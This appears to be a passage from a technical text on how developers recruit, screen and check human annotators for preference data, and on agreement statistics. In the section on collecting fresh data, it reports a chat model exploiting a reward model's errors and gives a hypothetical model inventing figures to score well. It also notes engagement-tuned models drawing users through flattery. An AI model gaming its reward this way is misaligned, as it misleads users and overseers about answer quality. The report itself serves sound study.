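These figures hold only if the answer key is right. If the key to the 20-item test has two mistakes, someone with 90% accuracy has a 77% chance of passing, down from 96%. Questions of taste may have no right answer. When OpenAI researchers compared pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A developer can restrict its gold items to clear cases, but then a high score is weak evidence of how well someone will handle hard ones.

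### Should annotators agree with the developer?

In its early work on language models, OpenAI left quality assurance mostly to a vendor. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI ran the checks and sometimes compared its workers' labels with a few made by the researchers. The researchers later measured the labels' quality and found that they contained useful information but were worse than their own.

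A year later, OpenAI ran the process itself for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Its researchers first compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of examples. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

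For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI gave applicants a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, and OpenAI paid by the hour so that annotators would not lose money by working carefully. It hired 56 contractors, but five produced around half the data. If one of those five misunderstood a rule, the mistake could affect about a tenth of the dataset.

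Besides taking the test on sensitive speech, InstructGPT's applicants ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels and an average of 6 out of 7 for the writing. These were soft limits, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. The 75% is not comparable with Meta's requirement of more than 26 out of 31, because the two companies used different questions.

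For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, Anthropic invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, to talk with its models. It kept working with those who had the most sophisticated and varied conversations. Anthropic guessed that good writers would also judge answers better, and it found writing easier to spot-check than judgment. It did not select annotators for agreement, although Coyne points out that it banned a few whose data were very poor.

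Anthropic later found that its workers, though good writers, made the same choices as its researchers only about 63% of the time, which the company called poor. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic also did not compare them with weaker writers, who might have agreed with the researchers even less.

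The project behind *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions, combined several of these methods. About 40% of the annotators came from within the project, and the rest came through an outside contractor. The outside applicants rated answers, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones and explained their low ratings. From 70 applications, the project chose people for their agreement with gold ratings, the clarity of their explanations and their knowledge of the subject. The written explanations are useful because someone can reach the expected rating for a bad reason, such as marking down a false answer only because it is short.

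Both external and internal annotators then rated and ranked 100 gold-labelled samples. They received individual reports on their errors and discussed difficult cases in groups. Only people whose agreement with the expert labels met the project's threshold could begin live work. Kocoń and colleagues do not state the threshold, so readers cannot judge how selective the procedure was.

The project also protected its staff by showing toxic, controversial or adversarial prompts only to specially trained annotators at one of the institutions. This should make judgments on these prompts more consistent, but it means a small group at a single institution decided what counts as a good answer on Poland's most disputed subjects.

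### Checks during the work

An entry test cannot show whether people remain careful for months. For the summary project, OpenAI took 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so that it could compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. In most batches, it also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. A change in how often annotators preferred the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that this rate stayed roughly constant. This check is useful for subjective work because nobody has to decide which summary is right.

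OpenAI also asked annotators to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. People who have already read the post can fill in missing information without noticing. For example, if a summary reads "She told her sister that she was moving out," someone who knows the story may not notice that the sentence doesn't make clear which sister is moving out.

Overlapping labels can also improve the data directly, by letting a majority decide. OpenAI found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with its researchers from 72% to 77%. If each annotator had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every item, and their errors were independent, a majority of three would match with probability

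0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

The observed 77% is lower than this, which suggests that annotators tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items. Those items may have been especially hard, or the annotators may have shared a preference that the researchers lacked. In either case, adding more votes helps less. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, because collecting three would have cut the number of comparisons to a third.

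Second review works best when annotators can challenge the reviewer's judgment. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI describes often having a second annotator comment in detail on the first one's work, and giving the first a chance to reply. At Meta, the content managers' decision appears to have been final, which is faster but left annotators who had followed the guidelines correctly with no obvious way to dispute it.

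For Llama 3, Meta added an editing step. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could rewrite it or tell the model how to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Nobody else checks the annotator's work in this step, but editing helps when both original answers are poor, because the reward model is also trained on a better one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes a quality analysis that Meta used to give annotators regular feedback, but does not report how much their work improved.

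Adjudication can settle many disagreements. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion probably revealed details that one of them had missed, but it may also have led some people to defer to a more confident or senior colleague. The final label looks the same in both cases, which is a reason to keep the original votes.

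In the Polish project, senior reviewers whom Kocoń and colleagues call "super-annotators" spot-checked every batch. They looked for extreme ratings, signs of fatigue and criteria applied differently to similar examples. When ratings of similar prompts diverged, they checked whether an annotator had misunderstood the guidelines or the guidelines had a gap. They also tracked how often annotators skipped items, which was allowed for up to 5% of rating tasks and 40% of ranking tasks. If annotators mostly skipped the hard ranking tasks, skipping 40% would make the finished set noticeably easier than the original.

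### Removing people and labels

OpenAI dismissed its lowest-performing annotators on the summary project, but excluding labels it had already collected from annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model. Most annotators on this one project had already passed a test for agreement, so these results do not show that a developer could safely keep labels from people who guess.

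Deleting labels also makes projects more expensive than they look. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports only the labels that OpenAI used in its experiments, but OpenAI also paid for quality-control questions and for data it threw away from workers who performed poorly.

A strict quality filter can remove too many difficult examples. When Meta prepared coding examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning, it had earlier versions of the model score answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect scores. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Human reviewers could make the same mistake if they reject every imperfect answer, because imperfect answers are more common on hard questions.

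Developers can remove some faulty data without human judgment. The Polish project used scripts to find pairs that had two identical answers, were missing text, contained answers to different prompts, or duplicated other pairs. Human reviewers then rejected about 95% of the project's machine-translated examples, largely because the meaning had shifted or the wording was unnatural.

But scripts cannot detect a misleading pair that is well formed. For some pairs, the Polish project had different annotators rate the two answers, averaged each answer's scores on seven criteria, and marked the one with the higher average as chosen. If a strict annotator gives the better answer an average of 3.5 and a lenient one gives the worse answer a 4, the worse answer is marked as chosen, although nobody preferred it. Good scores for fluency, fairness and length can also outweigh a bad one for correctness.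 The effect on the whole dataset was probably small, since only about 4% of the project's 57,374 pairs came from ratings. For the rest, a single annotator compared the two answers directly.

### What developers leave out

*Decoding Alignment* examined the public documents for six families of models using the same ten questions, including how developers hire, select and prepare annotators, and whether they filter preference data. Most of the answers came from papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2. The survey found nothing further about annotators in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards, and nothing on how Google selected them for Gemma or Alibaba for Qwen. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 describe outside platforms as responsible for engaging and managing its data workers. That description doesn't include what tests applicants have to pass.

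The survey suggests several reasons for the decline. Developers now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have few new human annotation methods to report, and they increasingly use AI feedback. The survey does not rule out commercial secrecy. The Polish account shows that developers could still publish such detail in 2025, but it comes from a publicly funded project with openness among its aims, so it is weak evidence about what large companies do.

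Even a complete description of a developer's procedures could not show that screening improves a model. To test that, the developer would have to compare a model trained on labels from people who passed its tests with one trained on labels from people who failed. Developers also change their procedures during a project. OpenAI's checks on the summary project became more rigorous over time, so its published description may fit the later labels better than the early ones.

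Meta did not report the share of answers its content managers rejected, which would have made its account much more informative. A rate of 40% would mean that the entry tests had let through many people whose work still needed major changes. If the rate were only 2%, that would suggest either that the tests had worked well or that the managers were too lenient.

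## How developers stage collection from simple to harder prompts

Meta asked the annotators who compared answers for Llama 2 to begin with relatively simple prompts. Over time, it asked them for more complex prompts and for ones that would teach the model new skills. An annotator might have started with "Suggest a name for a bakery" and later asked for a business plan for the bakery, with two revisions to fit a shrinking budget. Meta calls this a curriculum annotation strategy. The appendix on it in *Llama 2* is four sentences and a graph, and doesn't define "simple" or give the week when the instructions changed.

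Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which it says grew because new annotators joined and existing ones got faster with practice. The table shows four of the batches. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 25 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 47 | 163 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 31 | 215 |
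| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 32 | 259 |

The first seven batches contain a fifth of all the comparisons, while the last three contain 45%. If annotators wrote simple prompts only in the early weeks, those prompts make up a small part of the finished dataset. Staged collection therefore affects the mix of prompts as well as their order.

### Did the prompts get harder?

Meta says it collected more multi-turn conversations to make the data more complex, and the average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. But conversations had no more turns at the end than at the start, and prompts stayed at around 30 tokens from the sixth batch on. Most of the growth came from the answers, which models wrote. Answers may have grown because requests were harder, because later models were wordier, or both. Prompt length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a hard request such as "Prove that there are infinitely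 many primes" can be short. The figures also combine helpfulness and safety data, so a change in the mix could hide a trend in either.

For each new batch of helpfulness prompts, Meta sampled answers and recorded the highest and the median reward score. Both declined over time, which is Meta's main evidence that the newer prompts were harder on average. Improvements in the chat model can't explain the decline, because better answers should score higher.

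Average reward scores could fall because annotators moved to other topics or because new annotators wrote different kinds of prompts. Only score differences within a pair affect the loss, so a reward model could add two points to every answer about cooking and subtract two from every answer about tax law without changing the loss. Meta found that answers with higher scores also tended to get higher ratings from people on a seven-point scale, so the score levels carry some information, but it didn't report this check batch by batch.

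Annotators also marked more and more pairs as "negligibly better or unsure" and fewer as "significantly better". Meta's explanation is that its models had improved, so annotators often had to choose between two equally good answers. Harder prompts could also cause this if both answers failed, and new annotators may have been less confident. Rating each answer separately would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because two excellent answers and two useless ones can both produce a near-tie.

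Llama 2's good results don't show whether staging helped, because Meta changed so much else during those 14 weeks and reports no comparison group that worked without staging. A test would have needed two groups of annotators using the same models in the same weeks, one starting with simple prompts and the other writing a mixture of simple and harder prompts from the first day. Meta could then have trained a model on each group's data.

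It is still reasonable to argue for staging, because comparisons are probably most informative on prompts that the model sometimes gets right, and those prompts become harder as the model improves. If an early model fails completely at a difficult task, annotators can only say which of two failures is less bad, and if a later model handles a simple task perfectly, they have little to choose between.

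### Why developers collect again with each new model

Suppose that, in the first batches, answers with exact figures were usually better than vague ones. The reward model learns to score exact figures highly. Reinforcement learning then teaches the chat model to include more of them, and it invents some. The reward model has seen few answers with invented figures, so it still scores them highly. If annotators compare answers from the new chat model, they can mark the invented figures down, and the next reward model can learn from those choices.

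For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained a chat model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models' scores broadly agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher average scores, which suggests that the chat model was exploiting that reward model's particular errors.

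Anthropic thought the cause was a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. It had crowdworkers compare answers from its best chat models, added the results to the existing data, and trained new reward models and chat models roughly every week. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, Anthropic gave workers several versions of the chat model at once.

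Anthropic's final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of test comparisons from the early models. It agreed on 70% where an earlier reward model had picked the best of several answers, and on 67% where the answers came from the repeatedly updated models. Anthropic concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart, and Meta explained its near-ties the same way.

Workers clearly preferred the updated models, but Anthropic had trained these on about 20% more data and with better settings. It therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter models trained with the same settings and amount of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the early models, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Workers preferred the model trained on all three sources.

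This is good evidence for collecting fresh data, but it doesn't test whether simple prompts should come first or show why the fresh data helped. The mixed dataset included answers from a wider range of models, and its prompts came from different conversations, so variety may have mattered as much as newness. Lambert describes the need for on-policy data as an important assumption that is not well documented, although some research supports it.

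Meta's results for Llama 2 fit the idea that reward models work best on familiar answers. The Open Assistant project's reward model matched annotators on 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 53.8% of Meta's. Meta's own helpfulness model also did worse on Meta's comparisons (63.2%) than on Anthropic's (72.0%), so part of the gap arose because Meta's test was harder. The Open Assistant model's drop was larger, but the two models also differed in size and design.

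### What models lose between versions

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model with RLHF. The third, RLHF-V3, was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta had tuned it only on the best answers sampled from the second version. If those answers included few good rhymes, nothing in this tuning step would have preserved the skill.

For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all previous versions. It reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but gives no figures. Meta noticed the loss by reading the model's output, and a developer that looked only at average scores might have missed it. Any skill that annotators stop requesting once they move on to harder prompts could be lost in the same way.

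Adding new comparisons to old ones is less risky than relying on the old ones alone. Meta started with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept them in its training data as it collected new batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this combination of existing and new data "hybrid learning".

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new comparisons in each. It made the prompts more complex as the model improved, concentrating on areas where the model lagged. It trained the reward model on usable comparisons from every round, but mainly used the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a variety of answers helps in training a reward model, while DPO directly adjusts the current model, whose answers may no longer resemble those of earlier versions.

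*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) continues the pattern with 15 versions of a chat model designed to be engaging and to play characters, produced between January 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Seven came before the public launch and eight after it. The developers tracked progress using people's preferences between answers, reward model performance and live tests of user engagement. Engagement gives developers feedback that annotators can't provide, but users may spend more time with a model because of qualities a careful annotator would mark down, such as flattery.

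### Six weeks with a vendor

A developer that buys comparisons from a vendor has to fit this cycle into a contract. In Lambert's six-week example, the developer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow down what they want and how to collect it. More of the early data is discarded because of quality problems. Later deliveries are bigger, and the team hopes the data will visibly improve its model by week four or five.

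The developer needs working training and evaluation systems before the first delivery. Otherwise it can't tell the vendor in time what to change, and the data may be out of date before anyone uses them. Lambert warns that a first-time team may reach the final weeks without clear improvement, yet still have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Postponing isn't always possible, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and developers have to book sought-after subjects such as mathematics and coding well in advance. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model.

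This timetable gives developers another reason to start with simple prompts. If they are going to discard many of the early labels, they lose less by using easy prompts for them. But easy prompts may not reveal disagreements about hard ones. A developer and vendor might not discover until week five, when there is little time left to agree on a rule, that they disagree about how to judge a long, excellent answer with one serious mistake.

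Meta seems to have kept its early data. It trained the final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, although it may have removed poor ones before counting them. Discarding everything from the first two weeks would have removed only 1.6% of the total.

### Ordering tasks to teach annotators

Starting with easy tasks might also help annotators learn. Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021), in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, tested this with a fixed set of items. Ideally, a project would find the order that minimises the total time

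T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where each tᵢ is the time spent on the i-th item and depends on which items the annotator has already seen. But even 50 items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so Lee and colleagues estimated how difficult each item was and put the easiest first.

Lee and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers without medical backgrounds to label 60 tweets each. Every tweet repeated a misconception about Covid-19, and volunteers had to identify it from a list of six. The researchers controlled the difficulty through the five wrong options. For a tweet that blamed 5G masts, for example, the wrong options would be unrelated claims in an easy list and would include several similar claims about 5G in a hard one. Medical experts had already labelled the tweets, so the researchers could measure the volunteers' accuracy.

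All volunteers started with the same ten tweets. The groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy on these. Ten volunteers then saw the other 50 tweets in random order. A second group started with tweets whose words a language model could easily predict, which is a rough measure of how simple a text is. For a third group, a statistical model learned from each volunteer's times and chose the tweet it predicted would take the least time. The last group saw the tweets in their true order of difficulty, which a real project wouldn't know.

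| Order of the 50 tweets | Mean time per tweet | Median time per tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 s | 18.2 s | 84.7% |
| Most predictable words first | 23.2 s | 18.6 s | 83.6% |
| Shortest expected time first | 26.4 s | 20.7 s | 83.6% |
| Truly easiest first | 21.2 s | 18.0 s | 85.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The averages of all four groups were within two percentage points of each other, the equivalent of one tweet. The personalised order did not save a significant amount of time, probably because the statistical model had too few examples to learn from. In earlier simulations, such models needed 100 to 500 examples to consistently outperform the simpler language-model measure.

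Lee and colleagues estimate that showing easier tweets first saves each volunteer about 8 to 13 minutes. The larger figure comes from total times of 31 minutes for random order and 18 for the true easy-first order. But at the random-order average of 27.3 seconds per tweet, 50 tweets take only 23 minutes. The researchers capped unusually long times at 156 seconds when they calculated the averages, while the totals appear to include the full pauses. With the cap, the true easy-first order saves about five minutes. Its median time is almost the same as for random order, so most of the benefit came from fewer very slow responses. Some of those may have come from volunteers struggling with a hard tweet too early, and others from interruptions unrelated to the task.

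The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-values match a test that treats all 500 responses in each group as independent, but only ten people produced them, so one slow volunteer contributes 50 slow responses.

Preference annotation differs from this task. The tweets had known answers and the study took under an hour, whereas Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts and compared open-ended answers over several months. Paid annotators may also respond differently from volunteers, who have less reason to hurry. Lee and colleagues warn that a long easy-first sequence could bore people. They add that labeling only part of a large pool could leave a project with mostly easy items, and a model trained on them might do poorly on hard ones. A preference project that ran out of money halfway through its stages would have the same problem.

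Another way to teach annotators is to show them relevant examples as they work. *DEXA* (2020) describes a system that does this for non-experts highlighting phrases in clinical trial reports. The system uses some expert-labelled items as examples and mixes the rest into the work as hidden tests. The non-experts' labels agreed closely with those of experts. A preference project could use its gold items the same way, for instance by showing a solved comparison about medication when an annotator reaches another medication question.

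Annotators may improve through practice alone. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. Average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. The later labels also made slightly better training data. A language model given 30 labelled examples scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators' majority labels.

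The gain is small, and familiarity with the repeated texts may explain part of it. The annotators also had a calibration session after the first round. The texts were not ordered by difficulty, so such ordering did not cause the improvement. Llama 2's longest-serving annotators may similarly have become better at comparing answers over the 14 weeks, regardless of the kind of prompt they started with.

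## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Carefully screened, trained and supervised annotators can still produce unreliable labels. Developers can check reliability by having two people judge the same pair of answers, or by having one person judge it twice. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's early datasets, two people made the same choice about 63% to 77% of the time. Few projects have measured how often annotators repeat their own choices.

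### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It includes matches that happen by chance, so two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

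Suppose two annotators judge pairs in which one answer is correct. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the correct answer appears equally often on the left and on the right, chance agreement is 0.5, so

κ = (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

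| Accuracy of each annotator | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Annotators can therefore be more accurate than their agreement rate suggests, but only if their mistakes are independent. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer have a kappa of 1, but both are wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

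Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compares two automatic filters for controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was 0.09. One filter flagged 1,052 questions and the other flagged 87, with 64 in common. Nearly all the agreement came from questions that neither filter flagged.

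Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the 80% example, alpha is 1 − 0.32 / 0.5, or 0.36 again. Kraus and Kroll recommend kappa for two annotators and alpha for larger groups in which not everyone labels every item.

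Like weighted kappa, alpha can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa counts a gap of four points 16 times as much as a gap of one.

### Agreement in the main datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic published raw agreement percentages for their early data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported weighted kappas calculated from the individual judgments behind two newer datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported an alpha for a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

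| Data | People compared | Agreement | Left out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Two annotators | 72% | Not stated |
| OpenAI summaries | Annotator and researcher | 73% | Pairs on which either had no preference |
| WebGPT | Two annotators | 73% | Nothing reported |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | Prompts that annotators skipped as very unclear |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who supplied none | 77.3% | Not stated |
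| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworker and researcher | About 63% | Nothing reported |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 | Nothing reported |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39 | Nothing |
| Omni-Reward | Three annotators per pair | Alpha 0.70 | Up to 38% of samples |

These figures are not directly comparable. On a balanced two-choice task, 72% agreement is a kappa of 0.44 and 63% is a kappa of 0.26, but this conversion does not apply to weighted kappas. *WebGPT* counts half a match when one person marks a tie and the other makes a definite choice. Nvidia's original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back to study them.

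Omni-Reward has the highest figure for several reasons. Its annotators wrote an explicit criterion for each comparison, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking which answer is better. The three annotators were also doctoral students on the team that wrote the paper. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15%, about a fifth of the remainder, because the annotators could not reach a consensus. Jin and colleagues do not make clear whether the alpha of 0.701 includes the pairs removed for lack of consensus.

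Removing disputed pairs automatically raises agreement. The two annotators in the 80% example disagree on 32% of items. Discarding those items raises agreement to 100% and the share of correct labels from 80% to 94%. The other 6% are still wrong, but they can no longer be detected from the agreement figure. The discarded pairs probably also include many of the hardest ones.

InstructGPT's figures do not support the idea that screening makes annotators agree more. The annotators who supplied its training data had passed OpenAI's screening test, yet they agreed with each other less often than a separate group that had not taken the test. The gap of almost five points is larger than the margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the gap, and the two groups may have judged different material.

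Experts do not necessarily agree more than other annotators do. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's annotators agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two rates may be equal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* attributes much of the disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons.

### Near-ties are hard to predict

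Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Meta's accuracy figures for Llama 2's two reward models are indirect evidence of this. Each figure is the percentage of test pairs on which a model picked the same answer as the annotator.

| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
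| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The safety model was right on 94% of the clearest pairs but only 64.5% of all pairs, because so many were close. A single accuracy figure may therefore depend mostly on how many near-ties the test set contains.

Meta could have had a second annotator label the near-ties to test whether they contain anything a reward model can learn. An ideal predictor would match the first annotator at least as often as the second one does. If the second annotator matched the first on 65% of near-ties, a reward model that matched on 54.7% would be missing distinctions that people can see. If the two annotators matched on only 50%, no reward model could do much better than guessing.

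Meta reports that annotators agreed more often when answers were clearly different, which suggests that labels on near-ties are noisier. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An accuracy of about 70% can therefore be close to the best that the labels allow.

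### Careless errors, unclear instructions and different values

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation. For someone running a preference project, the practical question is whether to correct the annotator, rewrite the guidelines or keep both judgments. Repeating items and revising the guidelines can help to answer it:

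| Cause of disagreement | Would the annotator choose the same way again? | Would clearer guidelines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Often not | Only a little |
| Unclear instructions | Usually, after settling on one reading | Yes |
| Different tastes or values | Usually | Only by overruling some annotators |

If annotators slipped at random on 5% of pairs, each would repeat their own choices 90.5% of the time, and two annotators with the same underlying view would agree equally often. If they agree only 70% of the time, slips cannot explain the gap, so they must be reading the instructions differently or wanting different things.

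*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduces a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety, reports that researchers and annotators could not agree on what makes a response to a harmful prompt harmless. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple, and after they changed the criteria, agreement in quality tests rose by about 15%. Annotators' values are unlikely to have changed in that time, so the increase probably came from the new criteria.

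Training can have a larger effect. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers first rated written explanations with an alpha of 0.139. The researchers then trained a different group with examples of low, moderate and high quality, tested its members and retrained those who failed. This group's alpha was 0.721. Part of the gain may come from using different people, and part from the examples, which taught the second group to rate as the researchers did.

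Even perfect instructions would leave some disagreement. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether questions called for a subjective or value-based response. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), even though everyone had been given definitions of both terms and a practice question. They argue that researchers should remove disagreement when a task has an observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and keep it when people have to draw on their own beliefs. Most preference tasks involve both kinds of judgment.

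### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators chose different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

They developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

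| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

The two remaining causes, which also concern refusals, each applied to 5% of disputes or fewer.

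One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one answer, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable database. In the other, it acted as the server and printed a command prompt. Annotators could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted. Another prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea and the other listed methods, so disagreement over them is closer to a conflict of values.

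Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes, but their evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. They inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Their list of causes has no category for a careless annotator, since "errors" means faults in the model's answer. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the researchers could easily have counted it as a dispute about length. They also did not report how often answers differed in length when annotators agreed. If that was also about 40% of the time, differences in length would explain little of the disagreement.

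A second result gives their conclusion some support. They trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and it distinguished disputed pairs from undisputed ones better than standard reward models did. Disagreement therefore follows patterns in the text. But people also make more careless errors on difficult pairs, so a predictable dispute isn't always about values.

The scores from standard reward models give little indication of whether annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, and its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they didn't.

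### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers should first check whether annotators have stable preferences. They start from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

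Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They first looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both rates probably overstate the inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, a different answer may have deserved a different score. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, annotators gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, in line with that judgment.

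The three equivalent pairs of prompts are a better test. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

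In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model. They classified the causes by hand:

| Suspected cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
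| Misreading or confusion | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in the first group, partly because the researchers used the type of content to assign cases to groups. They also selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases give examples of inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

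### The harm verdicts that flipped

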